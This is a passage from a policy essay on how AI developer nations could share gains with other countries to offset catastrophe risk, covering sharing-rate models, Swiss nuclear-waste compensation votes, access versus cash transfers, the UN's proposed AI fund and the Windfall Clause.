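A fixed payment is simpler to negotiate than a share, but it gives the developer nation no reason to choose a safer programme, as with the earlier flat payment of 30 units. If the payment is due only when AI goes well, the developer nation has a slight reason to choose more risk, because a catastrophe would cancel the debt. In the square-root example, a fixed debt of 10 units raises its preferred risk from 16% to 17.4%. A fixed payment can reduce the risk only if it is so large that the developer nation abandons AI.

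With a proportional share, the developer nation gives up part of any extra gain from taking more risk, which is why its preferred risk falls in the table. However, the table measures gains in welfare, while a contract would share money. For a country that expects to become many times richer, this difference can entirely eliminate the fall in preferred risk.

Suppose AI multiplies the developer nation's consumption by 1 + 100√r before any sharing, and v = 6. The nation chooses the risk r that maximises its chance of survival times its utility, (1 − r) × u(c). With logarithmic utility, it prefers a risk of 5.0% if it shares nothing and 5.1% if it gives away 75% of the extra consumption. With γ = 2, giving away 75% doubles its preferred risk, from 0.7% to 1.4%. Sharing reduces the nation's incentive to take risk because it keeps less of each extra dollar, but it is also poorer than without sharing,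 so each dollar it keeps is worth more to it. These two effects nearly cancel with logarithmic utility, and the second is stronger with γ = 2.

A threshold can correct this. Suppose the developer nation keeps everything until its consumption is six times today's level, then gives away 75% of anything beyond that. It would be rich even without taking more risk, and would keep only a quarter of what more risk would bring, so its preferred risk falls to 2.8% with logarithmic utility and to about 0.25% with γ = 2.

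However, the threshold can leave other countries with very little money. With logarithmic utility, the developer nation goes well past the threshold, and the others receive almost nine times its present consumption. With γ = 2, it stops almost as soon as it reaches the threshold, so the other countries are safer but receive almost no transfer. A scheme that must also raise large sums for poor countries would need a lower threshold, which would reduce the risk less. If the nation with γ = 2 keeps everything only until its consumption has tripled, its preferred risk is 0.7%, about the same as without sharing.

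Whether the simple rule works therefore depends on who makes the decision. A company trying to maximise its dollar profit values the hundredth billion about as much as the first, so the table of sharing rates describes its incentives fairly well. The table is a poor guide to the incentives of a cautious government that expects its citizens to become ten times richer.

### Measuring each country's share of the loss

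Countries would have less room to exaggerate if payments were based on public statistics, since a country can't easily inflate its population to claim a larger payment. The main choice is between population and output. The first two rows of the table use 2025 figures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which measures output at purchasing power parity, adjusting for differences in local prices. The third row measures output at market exchange rates. The last column treats the United States and China as a bloc that makes one decision and shares with everyone else.

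| Measure of the loss | United States | China | Sharing rate for the two together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 4.3% | 17.5% | 78% |
| Output, adjusted for local prices | 14.6% | 19.6% | 66% |
| Output at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 57% |

Population is the natural measure if everyone dies and every life counts the same. GDP is suitable if each life is valued at what people in that country could pay to protect it, which makes an American life count for more than a Nigerian one. Few governments would endorse that principle in a treaty, but a formula based on GDP would apply it implicitly.

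The choice between measuring loss shares by population and by output matters most to poor countries. The IMF's group of 58 low-income developing countries has 20% of the world's people and 4.5% of its output. If each country's share of the gain equalled its share of the loss, the group would receive more than four times as much under the population measure as under the output measure.

An error in the loss share also leaves some excess risk. Suppose population is the right measure but the contract uses output adjusted for local prices, so the two developer nations share 66% of the gains instead of 78%. In the square-root example, they would then prefer about two and a half times the optimal risk.

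The rates are higher if the developer nations decide separately. Based on population, the United States would have to share 96% of its gains and China 83%, with each counting the other among the recipients. Congress seems very unlikely to approve a large annual payment to China. Leaving the rival out would make the contract easier to sign, but each country would then ignore the harm its programme could do to the other.

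None of these measures suits every catastrophe. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with weak health systems, while a collapse of digital infrastructure might do the most damage in rich ones. A contract could use population as the default and allow a different formula if researchers had good evidence about which kinds of disaster are most likely.

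### Whether payment buys acceptance in practice

The first calculation assumes that people who turn down a risk will accept it if they are paid enough. The best-known evidence against this comes from Switzerland, where authorities have spent decades looking for a place to bury radioactive waste.

In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) surveyed Swiss residents about a nuclear waste repository in their own community. About 51% were willing to accept it without compensation, but support fell to about 25% when the researchers added an offer of payment. The offer seemed to displace residents' altruistic motive, whereas economists such as Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had assumed that a payment would simply add to it. The study took up Richard Titmuss's 1970 argument that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty.

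The village of Wolfenschiessen, in the canton of Nidwalden, later voted on a real offer. According to Année politique suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, the village would get 3.5 million francs a year for 40 years, and the canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same. In June 1994 the village agreed to host the company that would build the repository. The vote was 63% in favour, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*.

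The canton had the final say, and in June 1995 52.5% of its voters rejected the proposal. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they voted no again in 2002, with 57.5% against, although the proposal was now only for a test gallery. The village again voted in favour.

Most voters in the village said yes with millions of francs on offer, so money doesn't always destroy support. The votes don't show that the money persuaded them, because nobody held a second vote without it. The survey did compare answers with and without payment, but its question was hypothetical. The canton may have refused partly because its payment was much smaller per voter. The free electricity was worth about 125 francs a year for each of the canton's roughly 28,000 voters.

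Later evidence is more favourable to payment. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues ran a randomised choice experiment, in which people chose between options with randomly varied features. People were less willing to accept nuclear power when they faced the prospect of a waste repository nearby. The researchers attributed part of the opposition to free riding, as people wanted the electricity without the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free riding.

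Researchers disagree about why an offer of money might backfire. People may infer danger from the offer, reasoning that nobody would pay so much for something harmless. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) doubt that this explains experiments in which children earn money for picking things up or sorting papers. They cite a survey by Bowles and Polania-Reyes in which theories of this kind fitted only about a third of the economic experiments reviewed. In much of the evidence, payment instead seemed to make people see the situation as a deal rather than a chance to help others.

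Payment is a more plausible signal of danger for frontier AI than for sorting papers. Most governments can't judge the risk of a new system independently, and a sudden offer of several percent of GDP would look like an admission that the system is dangerous. A developer nation could reduce this effect by publishing its risk estimate and the supporting evidence before offering money. Civic duty seems less relevant, because Swiss residents were helping to solve their own country's waste problem, while people in Ghana have no similar duty to help American companies build AI.

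A badly designed first offer may do lasting damage. Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst (2004), in *The Price of a Price*, model a society of altruists and egoists who all care about social approval. In their model, introducing a payment can reduce the number of people who contribute to a shared goal, and withdrawing it doesn't restore the old norm and may reduce contributions even further. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to test a sharing scheme with a small, temporary offer.

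Swiss practice has since separated payment from the question of danger. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy distinguishes compensation for proven damage from payment to a region for helping with a national task. Payment is also now negotiated after the site is chosen. The national waste cooperative chose a site at Stadel, near Zurich, in 2022, and describes it as the safest available. Talks about payment had begun by November 2024, with negotiations to follow in 2025, according to Bluewin's *Initial talks on compensation for repository in Stadel ZH underway* (2024). A similar order would suit AI. Governments would settle the highest tolerable risk before negotiating payment, so that a larger payment could not buy a higher limit.

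### Paying poor countries to accept a risk

A developer nation that wanted as many people as possible to accept its programme would start with the poorest. Raising consumption by 46% in all 58 low-income developing countries would cost about 2% of world output. The same percentage rise for Americans would cost nearly 7% of world output and cover about a fifth as many people. If people in the poor countries valued a year of life at two years of consumption instead of six, a 12% rise costing 0.5% of world output would be enough.

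Critics consider this exploitation. A negotiator could use Jones's observation that poor people would gamble more readily as a reason to offer them less. People might accept a risk of extinction because they need clean water or medicine that others take for granted, and agreement under that pressure is poor evidence that the risk is reasonable.

Defenders of payment can answer that the poor already bear the risk and get nothing for it. If the programme will go ahead anyway, refusing to pay them doesn't protect them. It is also patronising for outsiders to tell them they may not trade some safety for a better life, when people in rich countries do so by taking dangerous jobs for higher wages.

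The reply about existing exposure is correct and gives a good reason to pay, but it doesn't show that the payment buys consent. A country that can't stop the programme has no consent to sell, so the payment is compensation for a risk that others have imposed on it. The developer nation could not then cite the payment as permission to take more risk. The comparison with dangerous jobs holds only for a country that has a real power to refuse and can meet its basic needs if it does.

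Several rules would make exploitation less likely. Aid for basic needs could continue whether or not a country supported the programme, so that a country that refused would lose only the additional gains. The transfer could be proportional to population, which would give a Malawian the same claim as a German. The agreed limit on risk could be the same for every country, and negotiators could refuse to treat some signatories' desperation as a reason to raise it. These rules would make a transfer more expensive, which is part of their purpose.

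### Who can consent for a country

The Swiss case also shows how much depends on who gets to vote. The village approved the site twice, but the canton of Nidwalden rejected it both times. Hans Issler, president of the waste cooperative, wanted parliament to remove the cantonal veto, and Swissinfo reported the industry's complaint that 28,000 voters could decide the matter for the whole country. Parliament eventually removed the veto. When Nidwalden voted on the site again, nearly 80% were against it, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*, but the vote was no longer binding.

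An AI catastrophe could affect the whole world, so if 100 governments accept an offer and 90 refuse, the people in those 90 countries still face the same risk. A majority rule would impose that risk on them. A unanimity rule would give each government a veto, which the most cautious could use to stop AI altogether and the most opportunistic could use to demand a larger payment than anyone else. Using the same formula to set every country's payment, with no side deals, would remove much of the reward for holding out.

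Even a government that accepts the payment may not represent its people. A ruler could spend the money on the army, or accept a risk that most citizens would refuse if they knew about it. Children and people not yet born can't consent, and they would lose the most from extinction.

Elected governments accept some deadly risks on behalf of their citizens, including those who voted against them, when they license nuclear power stations or keep nuclear weapons. This gives a parliament some authority to accept a small risk from AI, especially if it has seen an independent estimate of the risk and can withdraw if the estimate changes. A minister who signs in return for a payment into the treasury has much less authority. A contract could require a public or parliamentary vote and direct payment of part of the money to citizens, who would then know what their government had accepted for them.

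## Choosing what to share: money, access or computing power

In the calculations so far, every transfer is a rise in consumption, as if the developer nation would pay in cash. It could instead let other countries use its AI systems or give them the means to build new ones. Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production: development resources are used to build an AI system, access lets people use it, and financial proceeds come from selling it. They expect a good scheme to combine several options.

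The table compares the main options. The last column shows how a transfer could add to the risk it is meant to compensate for. An API (application programming interface) lets other software use a model that stays on its developer's computers.

| Form of transfer | When recipients gain | Main cost to the developer nation | Can the developer nation take it back? | Danger it could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
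| Chips and data centres abroad | After years of building and training | Scarce hardware | Hard after delivery | Misuse, new frontier developers |
| Cloud computing | Within months, if they have skilled staff | Scarce hardware | At any time | Misuse, though the provider can monitor it |
| Use of a model through an app or API | At once | Running costs | At any time | Misuse, limited by safeguards |
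| Downloadable model | At once, if they have hardware | Lost sales | No | Misuse without safeguards |
| Cash from AI profits | When profits arrive | The sum paid | Future payments only | Little, unless it buys chips |
| Shares in AI companies | As companies pay dividends | Part of all later profits | By freezing or seizing them | Owners who profit from haste |

### Resources for building AI

Development resources include computing power (or compute), skilled staff, data and knowledge of how to train models. The United States has 75% of the compute in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to figures Guterres gave in July 2026, reported in *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. Governments could buy a shared pool of machines for approved users in many countries, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. They could also subsidise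 cloud computing, so recipients would not have to buy hardware.

Local developers could then build systems that foreign companies have neglected. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation report in which leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba. But compute is of little use without engineers, data and reliable electricity. Dennis and colleagues note that only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a global hub to coordinate technical help, modelled on the UN's centre for climate technology. Even with such help, most recipients would wait years for the gains.

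Sharing compute also leaves less for frontier development, since a chip sent to Nairobi is no longer available to train the next American model. Dennis and colleagues warn that moving resources away from leading developers could delay medicines and growth that would have reached poorer countries anyway. They also cite researchers who would welcome the delay because it would leave more time for safety work. If the frontier programme is taking more risk than is best for the world, slowing it could benefit recipients more than the compute itself.

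That benefit disappears if a recipient uses the compute to compete at the frontier. In one model that Dennis and colleagues discuss, sharing technology can bring a lagging country close enough to the leader that it decides to compete. Most countries, such as Malawi, are too far behind to become frontier developers with a subsidised cluster, but a large shipment of chips might help France or the United Arab Emirates do so. Cloud computing is safer than exported hardware because the provider can look for signs that a customer is training a high-risk model.

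Few developing countries could afford to add much money of their own. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt leaves their governments little money for costly AI industrial policies, but that adopting existing AI is feasible. For most of them, access to finished systems would bring larger gains sooner.

### Access to AI systems

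Developers can let people use a model through an app or an API, or publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. Governments could subsidise access abroad, as donors subsidise vaccines through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues knew of no leading developer that used a sliding scale at the time. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month, and it later offered Indian users a free year.

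The list price can greatly overstate the value of free access. Suppose a developer nation gives a $20-a-month subscription to everyone in a country where the average income is $1,145 a year. At list price, the gift is worth 21% of income, and the simple formula with logarithmic utility and v = 6 gives an acceptable risk of 3.1%. A person who would have paid only $20 a year for the subscription gains less than 2% of income, which justifies a risk of just 0.3%. The value could also exceed the list price, for example in a clinic with no doctor. A contract should therefore value access using evidence of what recipients gain, not the developer's price.

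Sharing access can raise the risk that recipients would accept at little cost to the developer, since each extra user adds only the expense of running the model. But it does little to lower the risk that the developer nation prefers, because free access for people who would never have paid, unlike a high sharing rate, takes away almost none of the extra gain from a more dangerous programme.

It is harder to decide how much control developers should keep over access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how Volvo let rival carmakers use the three-point seat belt without paying royalties after one of its engineers invented it in 1959. Drivers everywhere benefited, and Volvo could not later withdraw the design from a country that displeased it. Downloadable models offer countries similar security, but a model, unlike a seat belt, could help someone make a biological weapon. Once a developer has published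 the weights, it can't recall the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it. A developer that provides access through an API can monitor use and block dangerous requests, but it can also cut off an entire country.

Narrow systems avoid much of this conflict. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and applications for health care, farming and public services, which have fewer dangerous uses than general-purpose models. For example, a developer could let a ministry download a tool that recognises crop diseases without ever needing to recall it. Such tools would also be available early enough to serve as a small advance on later payments.

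### Money from AI profits

Cash adds the least danger, because a country that spends it on roads or clinics gains no dangerous capability. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to value cash more than goods of the same price, because they can spend it on whatever they need most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see advantages in providing technology, because aid money often comes with conditions and distortions. They point to mobile phones, which helped people in low-income countries earn more and get better education and health care. This is a good argument for using technology to meet basic needs where it works, but a weaker one for using it to compensate countries for a risk of extinction. That compensation would have to be large, and no country could usefully take a large part of its national income in AI services.

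The simplest way to raise the money would be to tax AI profits and expand foreign aid. Developer nations already have tax authorities and aid agencies, so they could start quickly. But unless a law tied the aid budget to AI profits, legislators would set the budget each year under pressure to spend the money at home. Developer nations would also choose the recipients and could favour their allies.

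A multilateral fund could collect money from several developer nations and companies and distribute it under one formula, such as one based on population. Dennis and colleagues think a joint fund might have more legitimacy than separate schemes and give the whole industry a stronger reason to take part. But donors could still stop paying, and members would have to agree on who governed the fund.

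Shares in AI companies would give other countries a claim on profits before the companies earn them. Dennis and colleagues suggest a multilateral version of the proposed AI Growth Bond, in which a group of governments would use a fund to buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's value would rise with that of AI companies, and no legislature would need to approve each dividend. The developer nation could still freeze the shares or tax the dividends heavily, and the companies might reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends.

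Even a large stake might pay little. Suppose that AI companies become worth $100 trillion, not far below today's annual world output, and that a fund holds 10% of their shares for the roughly 6.5 billion people in non-developer countries. If the shares paid 4% a year, each person would receive about $62 a year. That is 0.6% of average output per person in those countries, and with v = 6 it would justify a risk of about 0.1%. Shares give a claim only on company profits, while the developer nation may receive much of its gain as higher wages, cheaper services and longer lives. A tax could capture more of that gain.

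Equity also affects companies and governments differently. A government whose citizens own less of the industry has less to gain from letting it take risks, but the companies' managers would still try to raise the share price, whoever owned the shares. Foreign beneficiaries might push for more caution if their shares carried votes. They might also push for less, since a finance ministry that depended on AI dividends could oppose a safety pause that threatened that income.

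### AI dividends usually stop at the border

The best-known proposals for sharing AI wealth would pay only people in the developer nation. In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American Equity Fund, funded by taxes on large companies and land, that would pay every adult US citizen. Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America* (2025) would have AI companies contribute to a fund for American workers and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Windfall Clause is an exception, because a company could use it to pay people anywhere.

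Politics explains much of this pattern, since foreigners don't vote in American elections. A domestic dividend could reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs, but it would not close the gap between the risks that countries accept, because the developer nation as a whole would keep the same share of the gain. It might even widen the gap, because voters who received a cheque that grew with AI profits would have a new reason to support faster development, while people abroad would face the same danger.

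A domestic fund could still be a useful starting point. The law creating it could reserve a fixed percentage of the shares for foreign beneficiaries from the start, while the shares are worth relatively little. Adding foreigners later would mean taking valuable dividends away from citizens who had come to expect them.

### The UN's proposed $3 billion fund

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries gain access to AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). The money would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He said the target was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue.

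The fund is meant to build capacity, not to compensate anyone for risk. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres's report to the United Nations General Assembly, repeats an expert panel's aim of putting "a floor under the AI divide". It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop their own leading models. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable power and internet connections, few experts and little prospect of private investment. The report suggests that they start with a small amount of local computing and add cloud services, paid for by aid, philanthropy or their own revenue.

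For that purpose, $3 billion is a substantial sum. It would give 100 countries $30 million each, enough for training programmes, datasets and modest computing centres. It would also add little risk at the frontier, because training a frontier model costs much more than each country's share. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million, and newer models need far more.

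As compensation, the sum would be negligible. Divided among 6.5 billion people, $3 billion is about 46 cents each, while average output per person in non-developer countries is about $10,500. If everyone received 46 cents every year, the formula would give an acceptable risk of 0.0007%, or about one in 140,000, with v = 6 and output treated as consumption. If the 46 cents were a single payment that had to cover 40 years of remaining life, the acceptable risk would be about one in 5 million. The choice of γ makes no difference to sums this small.

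Concentrating the money would help, but not enough to justify a large risk. If it all went to the IMF's 58 low-income developing countries, each person would get about $1.80. For someone who consumes $800 a year, a single payment of that size would justify a risk of about one in 100,000. Capacity building might produce more than it costs, but even if each dollar led to ten dollars of extra consumption, the risk justified worldwide would rise only to about one in 500,000. Compensating all non-developer countries for a 1% risk would take roughly $4 trillion a year.

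Contributions to the fund would be voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists three possible sources: technology platforms, digital asset exchanges and joint financing with development banks. The platforms might give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At those rates, raising $3 billion from platforms alone would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions.

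In July 2026 the fund was still a proposal. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, expected no fund before September and thought it too early to discuss figures, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). She was speaking in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew representatives from 170 countries. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the dialogue ended with general calls for inclusive governance and international cooperation. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

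IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, in written submissions to the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A fairly small offer of skills and computing power might therefore win governments over to a scheme. It might also lead them to accept a programme they would have opposed if they had given safety more weight.

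The fund would need donors from countries that disagree about the UN's role. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. The committee was not voting on the fund, but a voluntary fund would struggle without money from American companies or European governments.

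Practical cooperation has advanced further. UN India reported in February that member states had agreed to form a network for building AI capacity. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund to bridge technology* reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres to take part by July. The India summit also produced a declaration with a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources.

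### Gifts and sales

Governments and companies often announce gifts and sales together as cooperation. A sale can leave the buyer much better off, but the seller expects a return and gives up none of its gains. The risk a country will accept already reflects what it gains from buying AI, so treating the sale as benefit sharing would count those gains twice.

American programmes have mainly promoted sales. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million of financing between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which the United States launched in 2024, was closer to a gift, because it pledged $100 million for training and wider access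 in developing countries.

China presents its programmes as cooperation. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative named "shared benefits" as a principle and promised help with infrastructure and access to AI products. China's World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The value of membership will depend on how much money, technology or training China provides, and on what it asks for in return.

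Company partnerships are also mostly commercial. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, announced a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya in 2024. It includes a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers, but the companies can expect to earn money from much of the investment. OpenAI for Countries, which began in 2025, offers governments local data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI also wants partner countries to invest in its wider data-centre project, so some money would go to the developer nation. The free year of ChatGPT in India is a gift to users, but it may also be a way to attract paying customers.

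Some of the clearest gifts come from philanthropists and from countries outside the leading pair. Gulf News mentions the $1 billion AI for Development initiative in Africa, which the UAE government announced in 2025. In a white paper, the Emirates Foundation urges donors to fund work that investors neglect, such as local-language data and independent testing. It puts venture capital investment in AI at $258.7 billion in 2025 and says that less than 1% of AI investment goes to social impact.

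A designer can work out how much of a deal is a gift by comparing it with ordinary market terms. If a country pays $60 million for computing services that would normally cost $100 million, the gift is at most $40 million. The gift is smaller if the country also promises to buy from one supplier, grants mining rights or supports the developer nation in UN votes.

### Dependence and coercion

Recipients worry that a gift could become a means of control. In one scenario Dennis and colleagues describe, a country comes to rely on a foreign model for its hospitals or tax office, and the developer nation then threatens to withdraw it unless the country changes some policy. A developer nation could also restrict trade in AI that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions and call that benefit sharing. To prevent this, a contract could measure the transfer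 against the access a country had before the restrictions began.

Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, argue in a 2026 joint statement that poorer countries already supply the AI industry with cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water while having little say in how it develops. They call for an end to this extraction and for public investment in computing power that the whole world can use. If they are right, part of any payment from a developer nation is overdue compensation for those inputs rather than generosity, and the developer nation could not also count that money as compensation for the risk of catastrophe.

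Wiaterek and Snoeij add that rivalry between the United States and China forces other countries to choose allies and suppliers. They point to global health, where countries that provided genetic material for research usually did not receive the resulting products, such as those for pandemics.

Defenders of sharing can reply that refusing help won't make a country independent. If it can't build its own frontier models, it will probably still buy foreign ones on the seller's terms. Competition between the two developer nations also gives recipients a choice, and some have bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India is OpenAI's second-largest market and could use its position to demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop them locally. Smaller countries have less to offer alone, but they could negotiate as a group.

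These replies are fairly convincing for schemes meant to promote growth. Dependence is a more serious problem when a scheme is supposed to show that other countries accept the risk. If a government would lose its hospital software by objecting to a dangerous programme, its silence is weak evidence of how much risk its people would accept. This is a strong reason to pay mainly in money and use access as a supplement. Recipients could save part of the money, giving them time to find another supplier if they fell out with the developer nation.

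If a scheme includes access, the developer still needs to be able to shut down a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues compare this problem to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which improved security but left a lasting inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons. A contract could limit abuse of the shutdown power by requiring any safety shutdown to apply in the developer nation too, so that a government could not cut off one country's access to punish it. It could also guarantee an older, safer model as a replacement and require long notice before any withdrawal for commercial or political reasons.

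## Drafting a profit-sharing commitment: the Windfall Clause

A company that had already earned trillions of dollars from AI would have little reason to promise other countries a share. The same promise costs little if the company makes it years earlier, when nobody knows which company, if any, will earn that much. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that companies make this promise early. A company would keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and give everything above that to all of humanity. Bostrom suggested that states could make a similar promise, which would take effect if one state's economy ever exceeded, say, 90% of world output.

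In 2018 Cullen O'Keefe, then an intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began to research whether company directors could legally agree to this. He described the work in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the resulting proposal in detail. A company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and pass it on.

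*The Windfall Clause* gives an example of how cheap an early signature could be. Suppose a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning profits that would oblige it to pay $488 billion a year from 2060. If it discounts future costs by 10% a year, the promise costs it $649 million in expectation, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If the same payments instead had a 10% chance of starting in five years, the expected cost would be about $288 billion, by my calculation. The companies most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the most reason not to sign, and their reluctance grows as the windfall gets closer.

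### How the payment rises with profit

O'Keefe and colleagues base the payment on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the combined output of all countries. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. They call profits above 1% of GWP a windfall, and found no company that had ever earned that much.

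The IMF puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion, so the brackets begin at $118 billion, $1.18 trillion and $11.8 trillion. A company with a profit of $2.36 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe nothing on the first $118 billion, $10.6 billion on the part in the 1% bracket and $236 billion on the rest. The table shows this and three other cases. The last two columns are my illustration. They assume the distributor divides the money equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, and they apply the earlier formula for acceptable risk, with v = 6, to someone on the average income of non-developer countries.

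| Yearly profit | Share of GWP | Payment | Part of profit given away | Payment per person | Risk it would justify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% | $0.10 | 0.0002% |
| $2.36 trillion | 2% | $247 billion | 10% | $30 | 0.05% |
| $11.8 trillion | 10% | $2.1 trillion | 18% | $257 | 0.4% |
| $23.6 trillion | 20% | $8.0 trillion | 34% | $968 | 1.4% |

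Setting the threshold as a share of GWP instead of a fixed sum stops inflation and ordinary growth from turning a normal profit into a windfall, but it also raises the threshold if AI makes the whole economy grow. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate the $488 billion payment mentioned above from a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect GWP to be $268 trillion. If GWP were twice as high, the same profit would fall below the 1% threshold and the payment would drop to about $45 billion.

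The payment also depends on how many companies earn the profits. One company earning 9% of GWP would owe $1.9 trillion at today's output. Ten companies earning 0.9% each would owe $94 billion in total, even though the developer nation's total profit would be the same. Competition might pass some of the gains to foreign customers through lower prices, but a designer can't assume that ten very profitable companies are competing hard. A contract could avoid this problem by adding up the profits of all signatories before applying the brackets.

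### What the largest companies would owe today

O'Keefe and colleagues applied their brackets to 2018 profits and found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco would have owed anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product.

Some AI companies have since crossed the lowest threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $132 billion of profit after tax for 2025, and the chip designer Nvidia reported about $120 billion for the year to January 2026. The Clause counts profit before tax, so both would owe something. The payments would be small relative to their profits, since even a profit of $200 billion leads to a payment of only $820 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because their yearly sales are still below $118 billion.

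No company is close to the 20% bracket, which begins at about nine times Alphabet's profit. The illustrative formula counts a company's profits from all sources, so Alphabet would pay mainly out of its advertising business. This is sensible, because a contract that counted only profits from AI would require someone to decide how much of each search advertisement's revenue came from AI.

O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to start making small payments long before a windfall, so that the distributor gains experience and signatories can't easily claim later that they never meant the promise to be binding. If Alphabet and Nvidia had signed in 2020, they would now be building a record of such payments.

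### Rates too low to align the risks

The earlier calculation found that the two developer nations together would have to share between 57% and 78% of their gains for everyone to prefer the same risk. The illustrative Clause never reaches that range, since even a company that earned all of world output would give away only 47%. And if the money were split equally among everyone on Earth, 22% of it would go to Americans and Chinese.

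A company that wants as many dollars as possible will choose its level of risk based on how much of each extra dollar it must give away. In the earlier square-root example, the developer nation prefers a 16% risk and the global optimum is 1%. Giving away 1% of each extra dollar would lower the preferred risk only to 15.7%. Giving away 20% would lower it to about 10%, and giving away 50% would lower it to 4%. These figures overstate the Clause's effect, because it would apply only to company profits, not the developer nation's whole gain.

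Raising the rate to 78% would leave a company almost nothing. If US tax law treated the payment as an ordinary charitable gift, the company could deduct it only up to 10% of its taxable income. It would give away $78 of each extra $100 and pay about $19 in tax, leaving about $3. The developer nation would still keep $22, but most of that would go to the treasury. I doubt any board would sign such a contract, so a rate high enough to align the risks would probably have to come from a law or treaty.

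O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause to compensate people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality and give every country a stake in AI going well, not to align the catastrophe risk that countries accept. They kept the rates low enough for signatories to compete with companies that don't sign. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explore using the Clause to ease the pressure on rival companies to deploy unsafe systems.

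### Whether directors may sign

Directors have a duty to act in their company's interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising away billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Courts there usually defer to directors under the business judgment rule, which protects honest decisions that turn out badly. Corporate gifts must also be reasonable in size, and the courts use the 10% limit on tax deductions as a guide.

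A payment of 18% or 34% of profits would far exceed that guide. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were later worth over $5 billion. A salary of that size would have been absurd for a company worth $100 million earlier that year, but the options were reasonable when nobody knew how the company would grow. In return for its promise, a signatory might recruit researchers more easily and face less hostility from governments.

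This argument is strong for a start-up but weaker for a company that already expects a windfall, because that company's promise has a high expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that directors could breach their duties by signing if windfall profits were imminent. Shareholders would normally have three years from signing to challenge the contract, so a company that signed early would probably be safe from such lawsuits by the time it owed large sums.

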